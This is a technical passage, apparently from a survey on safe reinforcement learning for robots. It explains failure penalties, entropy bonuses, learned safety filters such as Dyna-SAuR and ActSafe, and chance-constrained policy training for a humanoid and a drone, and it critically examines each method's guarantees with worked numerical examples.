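| Cautious route | 5 | 1% |
| Fast route | 8 | 3% |

The cautious route is the best option within the limit, but the robot chooses it only if the penalty is between 150 and 500. With a smaller penalty it takes the fast route, and with a larger one it never leaves the depot.

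If the cautious route has a reward of only 2, no penalty makes the robot choose it. The robot would prefer it to the fast route only if the penalty were above 300, and to staying in the depot only if the penalty were below 200. At a penalty of about 267, the fast route, the depot and any mixture of the two are equally good. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route a third of the time and otherwise stays in the depot, for an average reward of 2.67. But always taking the fast route scores just as well at this penalty, so training may end with a policy that breaks the limit. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a two-action example.

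The underlying difficulty, which Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan*, is that under a chance constraint the best action in one state depends on the risk the policy takes everywhere else. They look for deterministic policies because mission planners can interpret and repeat these more easily. With that restriction, the cautious route is best even at a reward of 2, but no penalty leads to it.

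Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics. An action counts as safe if the chance of ever failing after it, given the best later choices, is below a limit ρ. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty can meet their condition only if q·γᴴ exceeds ρ. But they also state that q cannot exceed ρ, which would rule out every positive penalty. The sketch can work only if there is a gap in risk between the two kinds of action, for example if safe actions have less than a 1 percent chance of failure and all others lead to failure within ten steps at least half the time.

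*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap instead of a penalty. The agent estimates how safe its current policy is and caps each action's task value at that estimate, so a high reward cannot make up for a lack of safety. It learns against an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. The convergence proof covers finite systems, and in tests with neural networks the trained policies had almost no violations. The designer still has to scale the safety values to match the rewards.

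### Rewarding a choice of actions

A safe policy can still keep the system at the edge of the viability kernel, where one disturbed action leads to failure. A failure penalty does not discourage this if the agent trains without disturbances. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues examine a second reward term that encourages the policy to act randomly. This term is the policy's entropy in the current state multiplied by a weight α, called the temperature. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability.

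The entropy term favours states with many viable actions. A safe policy gives no probability to unviable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most ln Λ, where Λ is the safety measure. This maximum is 1.39 with four viable actions, 1.10 with three and zero with one. At a temperature of 4, having four viable actions instead of three raises the maximum entropy bonus by 1.15 per step. In a grid world with a cliff, where every move has a reward of −1, this can make a detour worthwhile. Massiani and colleagues found that the most likely path moved further from the cliff as the temperature rose.

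A simpler scheme would reward the agent with ln Λ directly, but this could favour a state whose many viable actions nearly all lead to a state with only one viable action. An entropy reward counts only actions the policy might take, so the total also depends on the states those actions lead to.

When the objective includes an entropy term, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues therefore call a policy *δ-safe* if, in every viable state, each unviable action has a probability of at most δ. They prove that, for any positive δ and any temperature, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and brings it as close as desired to the best policy that uses only viable actions. If δ is small enough, the policy's *mode*, which always takes the most probable action, is completely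 safe.

The limit δ applies to a single action, so the risk of failure still builds up over a long run. Deploying the policy's mode avoids this risk, and engineers often do so after training anyway.

A higher temperature also requires a larger penalty. If a state has one viable and one fatal action, the fatal action is chosen with probability 0.001 when its value is lower by 6.9 times the temperature. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the difference in value that the penalty has to create to keep that probability. At a fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the policy unsafe.

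### Testing the policies with disturbed actions

Massiani and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained agents without disturbances using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that includes the entropy term, at ten temperatures with 25 random seeds each. They then ran each policy's mode for 100 episodes, adding random noise to every action.

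The pendulum started upright, and the agent earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which the motor could not recover. An episode failed if the pendulum reached 90 degrees. In the hopper task, the agent earned reward for moving forward and staying upright. Noise of up to 2 for the pendulum, or 1 for the hopper, can be as large as the agent's largest action. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure.

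| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

At higher temperatures, the agent held the pendulum more upright, which earned less reward but left more room for disturbances. The hopper results varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at a temperature of 1.0 and noise of up to 0.5. Some of the high-temperature agents had learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright, so part of the improvement came from giving up the task. The paper gives two values for the hopper's penalty, 500 in the text and 300 in the list of settings.

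Massiani and colleagues present the link between entropy and robustness as an empirical finding and do not prove how much noise the mode can withstand. They also disturbed only the actions. A gust or a slippery floor can push a robot in ways that none of its own actions would, and having many viable actions may help less against such disturbances.

### Failures during training

The theorems about penalties describe the optimal policy, which an agent reaches only at the end of training, if at all. An agent without a model or earlier data learns about the penalty by failing, often many times. The pendulum agents trained for 250,000 steps and the hoppers for a million. Falls do no damage in a simulation, but a real robot might not survive them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* aims to minimise failures during learning as well as after deployment.

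One reply to this objection is that the failures can be simulated. Thomas and colleagues let the agent learn a model of the dynamics and practise in it. The engineer specifies which states count as failures. The agent simulates ten-step sequences from states it has actually visited and applies the penalty to any failure the model predicts.

Their safety proof assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. The action it chooses is then safe in any state where some action has a worst-case value at least as high as the lowest return a safe policy could earn. Far from the data, the predicted sets may be so large that no action meets this condition. In the practical algorithm, several neural networks make the predictions, and the agent learns from their average because learning from the worst case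 made it too cautious to explore well.

In tests on four simulated robots, with five runs each, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or higher than those of model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. It still committed some violations, and it collected its first data with a random policy. A larger penalty reduced violations but slowed learning, so larger penalties can make the optimal policy harder to reach even though they leave it unchanged.

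Starting from a cautious policy, trained on earlier data or in a simulator, can also make early learning on the real system safer. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes how to train such a policy from data by learning a model and penalising the agent for leaving the situations that the data cover.

Both approaches need a model that is accurate near the edge of the kernel, since an agent that overestimates its brakes learns to brake too late. A model used only to constrain a given policy must classify the critical set and the nearest viable actions correctly, but its errors about other actions do not change what the policy does. Massiani and colleagues suggest learning simpler models for this purpose, which would predict only whether the permitted actions lead back to states that still have a permitted action.

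## A safety filter learned inside an uncertain model: cart-pole and walking robot

An agent that practises in a learned model learns useful behaviour only where the model is accurate. Eisele, Frauenknecht, Solowjow and Trimpe therefore also count leaving the well-modelled region as a failure in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter inside the model. A second policy then learns its task on the real system, with the filter correcting its actions. The designer supplies the failure set and some initial data, but no equations of motion. They tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a walking robot with 17 state variables, far more than a grid method can handle.

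### Safe and certain for T steps

The definition starts from the stochastic viability kernel of Doyen and De Lara, which here is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon is finite because Eisele and colleagues allow unbounded process noise, which rules out a guarantee for all time.

Doyen and De Lara assume known dynamics, whereas Dyna-SAuR has only a model made of seven neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The *certain set* E contains the state-action pairs for which a measure H of the model's uncertainty is at most a threshold λ₁. The *certain viability kernel* combines the two requirements:

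S_V(E) = { s : from s, some policy keeps the simulated system out of the failure set and inside E for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ }.

Suppose the pole is tilting and only a hard push can keep it from falling, but the agent has never tried a hard push at that speed. This state is in the true viability kernel but not in the certain one.

The probability 1 − δ covers only the process noise in the simulation. The method assigns no probability to model uncertainty, since a pair either belongs to E or does not. If the model is wrong somewhere inside E, a simulated 99 percent chance of safety may be a poor estimate for the real system. The certain viability kernel is a cautious set, and the method has no optimistic set to go with it.

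Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explain how H separates ignorance from noise. For a single state variable, let n² be the noise variance estimated from all the networks and d² the variance of their mean predictions. Once the model has drawn a next state, the remaining uncertainty about what the real system would have done has the variance

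n²·d²/(n² + d²),

and H is the entropy of a normal distribution with that variance. If n is 0.2 and the networks disagree by only 0.02, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.02. If they disagree by 0.2, it is 0.14.

This measure can miss disagreement between the networks, because the remaining variance can never exceed n². If the networks predict almost no noise, with n at 0.01, but disagree by 1, the remaining standard deviation is still 0.01, so the pair counts as more certain than either of the other two. The predictive safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues avoids this problem by using the share of noise in the total variance, which is nearly zero in this case. The problem may be rare in practice if the networks also predict larger variances where they lack data.

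Eisele and colleagues checked the certain set in one training run on the cart-pole. For each of five successive models, they compared predicted and true next states for about 420,000 state-action pairs. Every pair in E had an error below 0.01, and the accurately modelled region was considerably larger than E. The check covered only two slices of the state space, one with the pole upright and at rest and the other with the cart at rest in the centre. It therefore left out states where the cart moves fast while the pole is tilted, which the task requires.

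### The training loop

Dyna-SAuR repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter in simulated runs, which end in failure if they reach the failure set or leave E.
3. Train the control policy through the filter, both in the model and for 40,000 steps on the real system.
4. Add the real transitions to the data and return to the first step.

New data near the edge of E make the networks agree in more places, so E grows and the next filter can permit more actions. Each round trains the filter and the control policy from scratch so that they do not get stuck in behavior learned in earlier rounds.

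The filter must work with a policy that does not exist yet, so half of its simulated runs use actions from the previous control policy with added noise, and the other half use noise alone. Many of the runs start shortly before an earlier simulated failure (10 to 50 steps before it on the cart-pole), when a better action may still prevent the failure. Others start in states from high-reward runs, where an overcautious filter would reduce performance most.

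A simulated run also stops when the sum of H along its path exceeds a second threshold, because small errors add up over many steps. The filter receives no penalty when a run stops this way. In step 3, the control policy loses reward in proportion to how far the filter changes its action, so it learns to propose permitted actions itself.

### A cut through the action space

At each state the filter policy outputs a value u, which divides the action space into a permitted and a forbidden part. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. With one action variable between −1 and 1, such as the force on the cart, the cut works as follows:

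| Filter output u | Permitted actions | A proposed action of 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | at least 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | at least −0.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.25 | at most 0.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.75 | at most −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign of u determines which side is permitted, and its size determines how much the filter forbids. With several action variables, u is a vector of length at most 1, and the filter permits an action a if

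w·a ≥ b, where w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1)·‖w‖₁.

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. For example, u = (0.48, 0.36) has length 0.6, which gives w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0.28. The filter then changes a proposed action of (0, 0) to about (0.22, 0.17).

DH-RL, an earlier method that also learns such cuts, outputs w and b directly. Multiplying both by the same positive number gives the same cut, so infinitely many pairs of w and b describe each one. Some cuts also miss the action space. In the new form, each u gives a different cut, and every cut passes through the action space.

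A single flat cut suits systems whose dynamics are linear in the action, and Eisele and colleagues leave other systems to future work. Even for these systems, the cut is limiting when data are scarce, because with one action variable it always permits at least one of the extreme actions −1 and 1. If the agent has data only on gentle actions between −0.3 and 0.3, no cut can restrict it to that range. The initial data therefore have to include extreme actions, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of action variables.

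### From reward to time to failure

The filter policy receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the simulated system stays safe and certain. When the system leaves that region, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the run ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty is −100. If failure follows after exactly T successful steps, the total discounted reward is

Q = (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which can be solved for T:

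T = log((1 − (1 − γ)·Q)/2) / log γ.

| Successful steps before failure | Value Q at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −100 |
| 10 | −81 |
| 69 | 0 |
| 100 | 27 |
| 500 | 98.7 |
| no failure | 100 |

This reward alone would not train the filter to permit more actions than necessary. The training objective therefore subtracts a small multiple of ‖u‖, so that training favors the less restrictive of two equally safe cuts.

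The conversion is exact if the time to failure is fixed. If it varies, Eisele and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the formula gives a lower bound on the expected time. Suppose half the runs fail after 10 steps and half after 500. The average time is 255 steps, but the average value of Q is 8.9, which converts to only 78 steps. The formula underestimates the average because discounting gives early failures more weight.

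That is a useful bias in a safety measure, but even a correct average would give little information about δ. In this example, half the runs fail almost immediately. Q still limits the probability of an early failure. If Q is 98, the average of γᵀ is 0.01. Each run that fails within 100 steps has a γᵀ of at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so at most 2.7 percent of runs fail that early. This limit applies to the exact value of Q in the model, but Dyna-SAuR has only a neural network's estimate of it.

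### Cart-pole and Walker

The cart-pole system fails if the cart moves more than 4.8 units from the centre or the pole tilts more than 24 degrees. The goal is at 4.1 units, so the cart has to travel fast and then brake within a narrow margin. The simulated robot Walker has six action variables and fails if its height leaves a set range or its torso tilts more than about 52 degrees. If it jumps too hard, it is in an unviable state as soon as it leaves the ground, because nothing it does in the air can keep it below the height limit.

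Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods, using ten random seeds per task. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a failure penalty until the expected number of failures is within a budget. DH-RL learns its filter by interacting with a simulator. Infoprop-Dyna uses the same kind of uncertainty-aware model as Dyna-SAuR but has no protection against failure.

| Compared with | Dyna-SAuR's return on cart-pole | Dyna-SAuR's return on Walker | Dyna-SAuR's failures during training |
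|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | higher | about the same | at least 100 times fewer |
| DH-RL | higher | as high or higher | at least 100 times fewer |
| Infoprop-Dyna | lower | lower | at least 100 times fewer |

On the cart-pole, no seed had more than one failure. A single round includes 80 full-length episodes, so this is a very low rate for an agent that is still learning. The filter makes the return lower than Infoprop-Dyna's.

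The comparison favours Dyna-SAuR in one respect, because the three other methods learn about failure mostly by failing. The tests did not include other methods that use model uncertainty to explore cautiously, which would have been closer competitors.

Three further experiments each removed one design choice. When the filter learned w and b directly, it never became reliable on either task. Without the term that rewards permissive cuts, the cart-pole filter stayed safe but was too restrictive, which lowered the return. Without the special starting states, failures increased on both tasks. Changing the discount factor to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on the cart-pole. None of these experiments removed the requirement to stay inside E, so they do not show how much that requirement contributes to the improvement in safety.

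### A target without a certificate

The probability 1 − δ is the filter's target, but no step of the algorithm checks whether the filter meets it. Eisele and colleagues do not list δ among their settings. The discount factor replaces the horizon T, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to an average of 100 steps, although an episode can last 500. Filter training stops when the average length of the simulated test runs no longer improves, however often those runs still fail. Frauenknecht and colleagues, who include all four developers of Dyna-SAuR, state that the method gives no rigorous guarantees.

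A stricter test in the model would be easy to add, because each evaluation of the cart-pole filter already includes 2,000 test runs. If none failed, the failure rate in the model would be below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence. That result would still depend on the test policies, and the next control policy may propose actions that none of them produced. It would also depend on the model, whose networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

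*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the same difficulty for robots that learn a compact model from their observations. Its filter also treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, but a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation too. One remedy is to check for errors during operation, as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious when the errors grow. Dyna-SAuR, by contrast, corrects its model only between rounds.

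The predictive filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues comes closer to a guarantee. At each step it plans a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every state that the noise could produce must be safe and within the set where the model is certain, and the plan must end in a set where a controller can hold the system indefinitely. They prove that their calculation covers all these states if the noise is bounded, the dynamics are smooth enough, and the model is unbiased inside its certain set and never underestimates the noise. Their experiments use a simplified version, so the proof does not cover the reported results.

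Dyna-SAuR also needs a lot of initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and four million for Walker. To collect it, Eisele and colleagues ran a balancing controller without safety constraints, added noise to its actions and replaced every second action with a random one. At 100 steps per second, four million steps would take a real robot about 11 hours. The failure counts for all methods exclude this phase, so Dyna-SAuR's low count applies to an agent that already has a good local model. Logged data from another controller could replace this phase, but only if they cover the action space densely enough.

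On the cart-pole, the certain set expanded from the starting region to the distant goal, and returns rose with it. On Walker, the set grew less and returns soon stopped improving, although the robot learned a gait that was not in the initial data. Eisele and colleagues consider expansion in high-dimensional spaces a limitation of the method. One likely reason for the smaller growth is that nothing rewards the agent for approaching the edge of E. Another may be that each round adds only 1 percent to Walker's initial data. Training one Walker filter takes about seven hours and a whole run takes about 24, so a run has time for only about three rounds if each round requires training such a filter.

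### ActSafe: exploring where the model is least certain

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a direct reason to expand its safe set. It assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for each collision, and limits the expected total cost of an episode to a budget d. A policy belongs to the cautious set if its expected cost stays within d under every model that is still plausible. The agent picks the policy in this set whose path has the greatest model uncertainty, and learns from the result. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward.

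Suppose the budget is 25. A policy with an expected cost of 10 under the best estimate of the dynamics and 22 under the worst plausible model may run. A policy with expected costs of 8 and 30 is ruled out because 30 exceeds the budget, even though the policy looks safer under the best estimate.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the ActSafe agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. Here δ describes model uncertainty, the chance that the true dynamics lie outside the confidence intervals, while the expected cost averages over process noise. In Dyna-SAuR, δ describes the noise, so a 95 percent guarantee would mean something different in each method. Because ActSafe bounds only the expected cost, a single episode can still exceed the budget by a wide margin.

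The proof requires an initial set of safe policies and a norm bound on the dynamics, of the same kind SafeOpt uses. The number of episodes the proof requires for a nearly optimal final policy grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the best estimate of the dynamics did. The Dyna-SAuR experiments lack this comparison. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They approximated the worst plausible model by adding a multiple of the networks' disagreement to the cost, and tuned that multiple by hand. This version had far fewer violations than the three methods they compared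 it with, but earned slightly less reward than one of them. However, the proof does not cover this version, and it too began with a warm-up phase, 200,000 steps in which the agent did not have to be safe.

During ActSafe's exploration phase, the agent ignores its task and may perform it arbitrarily badly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a later paper from the same group, combines exploration and task performance in one objective and relies on a cautious backup policy. The agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the backup policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent may act freely if the estimate is 12 but not if it is 16. On a real race car steering around three tyres, the method earned roughly twice the reward of the backup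 policy and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training, averaged over five runs.

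## Limiting the failure probability of a whole policy: humanoid and drone

ActSafe limits the expected cost of an episode. A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode contains any failure at all. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

P(the state is safe at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a joint chance constraint on the whole policy. The agent needs no safe set, filter or model of the dynamics, because it can run the policy many times and count the runs that stay safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) develops a training method for such constraints and tries it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. A failure here is any step outside the designer's limits, whether or not the robot crashes.

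### Counting episodes or counting steps

Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms limit an expected cost, such as the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a policy takes ten unsafe steps in 4 percent of episodes and none in the rest. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, but its failure probability is 0.04. A second policy takes one unsafe step in 40 percent of episodes and none in the rest. Its expected number is also 0.4, but its failure probability is ten times as high. A budget of 0.4 admits both policies, while a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 admits only the first.

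An expected-cost algorithm can still enforce the chance constraint if the budget is strict enough. Every failed episode has at least one unsafe step, so the failure probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, and a budget of δ is enough. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses a similar conversion, with extra slack that preserves the required safety up to a chosen time horizon.

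This conversion can reduce reward. A budget of 0.05 rules out the first policy, which fails in only 4 percent of episodes. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy under the strict budget never achieves more reward than the best one under the chance constraint. For long episodes, the difference is at most about λδ, where λ is the rate at which reward rises as the permitted share of unsafe steps increases. If permitting one more percentage point of unsafe steps raised reward by 2 units, λ would be 200, and at δ = 0.05 the loss would be at most about 10 units.

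If an episode ends at its first unsafe step, the number of unsafe steps is either 0 or 1, so the chance constraint and the expected-cost budget coincide. They differ when the system can recover, as when a drone gets too close to an obstacle without touching it. After the first unsafe step in a run, further ones don't change the failure probability, so the chance constraint does not penalize the drone for staying too close, while an expected-cost budget counts every additional unsafe step.

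### One average over all starting states

The failure probability in this constraint is also an average over starting states. A policy that always fails from 4 percent of starts and never from the rest therefore meets the limit at δ = 0.05. A safe set at level 0.95 for the same policy excludes those starts. Without the safe set, an operator who has only the policy gets no warning when the robot is in one of them. If such starts become five times as common after deployment, the failure probability rises to 20 percent.

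Mestres and colleagues also vary the floor friction and the robot's sensor errors in their humanoid simulations, so the failure probability is an average over those too. A policy that always falls on the most slippery 4 percent of floors and never on the rest would meet a limit of 5 percent, but a robot that works on one of those slippery floors would fall every time. As with the delivery robot on the ramp, the failure probability combines process noise with uncertainty about a fixed condition.

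Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the averaging by requiring that, from every state in the safe region, the next T steps stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Some safe regions make this impossible because they contain unviable states, such as that of the fast car 15 metres from the wall. The designer must therefore exclude such states beforehand by choosing a region that is already a probabilistic controlled invariant set, as Gao and colleagues define it.

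### Learning from a yes-or-no outcome

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π in the direction that improves its results. The agent has no formula for the probability of a safe run, but it can estimate the gradient of that probability from the runs themselves:

∇P(safe) = E[ I · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here I is 1 if every step of the run was safe and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the actions in the run. Each term points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely. Since I is 0 for unsafe runs, the average points towards parameters that make the actions in safe runs more likely. The dynamics do not appear because they do not depend on θ.

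Suppose an episode has one step, and the agent takes a risky action with probability θ. The risky action fails half the time, and the alternative never fails. The probability of safety is 1 − θ/2, so its slope with respect to θ is −0.5. In the formula, safe runs with the risky action have probability θ/2 and weight 1/θ, so they contribute 0.5. Runs with the other action have probability 1 − θ and weight −1/(1 − θ), so they contribute −1. The total is −0.5, which matches the slope.

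Chen and colleagues point out that failed runs contribute nothing to this estimate, so if an untrained policy completes only one run in 100 safely, the agent learns nothing from the other 99. They therefore replace I at each step with two factors: whether the run has been safe so far, and an estimate of the probability that it will remain safe. A run that fails at step 80 still provides information about the earlier steps. They prove that this change reduces variance only for the factors themselves, and describe the same claim about the full gradient as an intuition.

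Their algorithm adds the probability of safety to the objective with an adjustable weight. At δ = 0.05, a failed run raises the weight by 0.95 times a step size and a safe run lowers it by 0.05 times that step size, so the weight stays level when one run in 20 fails. They prove that, with an idealised policy update, the failure probability meets the limit on average over a long training process, though individual policies along the way may exceed it.

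### A step close to the reward gradient

Mestres and colleagues want every policy during training to respect the limit. Let V be the failure probability minus δ, so that V is positive when the policy breaks the limit. Let g be the gradient of V, and r the gradient of the expected reward. Their update chooses the step ξ closest to r that satisfies

αV + g·ξ + (β/2)·‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. The term g·ξ approximates the change in risk, which may be larger the further the policy is below the limit. The last term keeps the step short, since the approximation gets worse with distance. If no step satisfies the condition, the update disregards the reward and uses −g/β, which reduces the risk.

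Suppose the policy has one parameter, α and β are both 1, g is 0.1, and the reward gradient proposes a step of 0.5. With a limit of 5 percent, the permitted steps are as follows:

| Current failure probability | Permitted steps | Chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.32 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5% | −0.20 to 0 | 0 |
| 5.4% | −0.14 to −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10% | none | −0.10 |

The parameter then moves by the chosen step multiplied by a step size h. If the gradients are exact and h is small enough, a policy that starts within the limit never breaks it.

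With estimates from a finite number of runs, the guarantee has two parts. Suppose the estimates have no systematic bias, and at each update there is a chance of at most δ̄ that their random error exceeds ε. If the first policy is within the limit, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, the failure probability stays below δ + c throughout K updates, where

c = ε + ε²/(2α(β − Lh)).

L describes how quickly g can change. If the first policy breaks the limit, its excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh with each update until it reaches the same margin. Bias in the estimates makes c larger. δ is the share of runs that may fail, while Kδ̄ is the chance that the algorithm gets misleading data during training.

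### How many runs the guarantee needs

To estimate V to within ε, the theorem requires

N ≥ 2B²·ln(4/δ̄)/ε²

runs per update, where B is the largest value a single run can contribute. With B = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ̄ = 0.001, that is about 6,640 runs. This accuracy is too low for a limit of 5 percent. Since c is larger than ε, the policies could fail in more than 10 percent of runs during training. Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by c if exact compliance matters, but here that would leave less than nothing. An ε of 0.01 would leave room, at a cost of about 166,000 runs per update.

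With δ̄ at 0.001, the guarantee also becomes vacuous after 1,000 updates, when Kδ̄ reaches 1. Lowering δ̄ to fix this takes fewer extra runs, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. At an ε of 0.05, about 10,700 runs per update are enough to keep the total chance of misleading data below 5 percent over 8,000 updates.

Estimating the gradient g requires far more runs, because the number needed also grows with the number of policy parameters. The drone's policy is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units and about 131,000 weights connecting these layers. Even if no run contributed more than 1 to any component of the gradient, an ε of 0.05 would require about two billion runs per update, whereas the training used 8,192 parallel simulations.

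### The humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, entirely in simulation. They then ran the policies on the real robots without further training.

| Task | Limits | Target δ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | body at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20° and pitch within 29°, centre of pressure inside the area supported by the feet | 0.1 | 520 million |
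| Humanoid squatting | body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 590 million |
| Humanoid crawling | body and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 790 million |
| Drone | at least 0.1 m clear of obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 790 million |

The humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second and the drone's 100 times. At those rates, the squatting policy had about 137 days of simulated practice and the drone about 91. The drone had to reach a target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight towards it.

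The main comparison was with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. With the same task reward, the new method broke the limits in far fewer walking episodes than PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which PPO did not. On squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same performance. It was also safer and performed better than constrained policy optimisation, an established expected-cost method. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as the new method only when the penalty weight was suitable, and the suitable weight varied greatly between tasks. For the drone, PPO had penalties for unsafe flight from the start, but it still gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The paper plots the violation rates over five training runs per method but does not state them as numbers.

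Mestres and colleagues trained none of these policies on the probability constraint itself, which they found tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead constrained an expected cost, which assigns almost 1 to each unsafe step and a slightly negative value to each safe one. Without discounting, keeping this expected cost at or below zero implies the chance constraint. But they discounted the costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a violation at the end of a 500-step humanoid episode counts for less than 1 percent of one at the start. Their correction for discounting multiplies the permitted failure probability by about 30 for an episode of this length. A target of 0.1 then becomes 3, which places no limit on a probability. For the drone's 1,000-step episodes, the factor is over 2,000.

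Each update also estimates costs by summing them over segments of only 24 or 32 steps, which cover less than a second of a ten-second episode.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theory's requirements for the number of runs or the step size, and that they have no tight bounds on the biases in their estimates. In the crawling task, they also lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, so the theorem does not cover the whole training process. They call the guarantees loose compared with the safety they observed. For the humanoid, α was 0.00002. With an ε of 0.05, the margin c would exceed 60, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The experiments therefore support the method as a practical way to train safer policies, but they do not establish a failure probability.

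The hardware tests do not fill this gap. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the paper does not report how many flights it made. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent would take 59 independent flights without a failure.

### When tossing a coin earns more

In the earlier delivery robot example, the best policy within a 1 percent risk limit took the fast route a third of the time and otherwise stayed in the depot. Shen and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under their constraint needs to mix at most two actions in each state, provided the dynamics and rewards are continuous and the actions bounded. The probabilities of the two actions can differ from state to state.

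Each action available in a state can be plotted as a point, with its risk on one axis and its value on the other. Mixing actions can achieve any combination of risk and value in the area between the points, and the best value for a given risk lies on the upper edge of that area. Each straight piece of the edge connects two points, so the agent never needs to mix more than two actions. If the permitted risk is zero, every action in the mixture must be free of risk, so the agent can take the best risk-free action without mixing.

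In a simulated example, a vehicle had to reach a goal beyond two dangerous regions. The best fixed policy went around them and earned a mean reward of 0.87. A randomised policy sometimes took the gap between them and earned 1.83. Both entered a dangerous region in 17 percent of runs. Once the limit on the probability of entering one reached about 22 percent, the fixed policy could use the gap every time and the advantage disappeared. The randomised policy thus meets its limit only on average over its random choices, because the risk is above the limit on any run where it takes the gap.

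To learn such a policy, Shen and colleagues train several ordinary policies with different limits and choose the best mixture of two. On a simulated navigation benchmark, this raised the reward at the same expected cost wherever reward grew at an increasing rate as the limit rose. Their theorem for these mixtures assumes that the agent draws one policy and follows it for the whole run, but their algorithm draws again at every step. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, an agent that keeps switching between them may hit it.

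### Remembering how much cost is left

Some systems can tolerate a limited amount of damage, and the best action then depends on how much has already occurred. Suppose a drone's motor can tolerate overheating once per mission but not twice. On the first leg, a headwind overheats the motor half the time. On the second leg, flying fast earns a reward of 10 and always overheats the motor, while flying slowly earns nothing and keeps it cool. The motor may overheat twice in at most 5 percent of missions. A policy without memory can fly fast only 10 percent of the time, for an average reward of 1. A policy with memory can always fly fast if the motor stayed cool on the first leg, and 10 percent of the time otherwise, for an average reward of 5.5 at the same risk.

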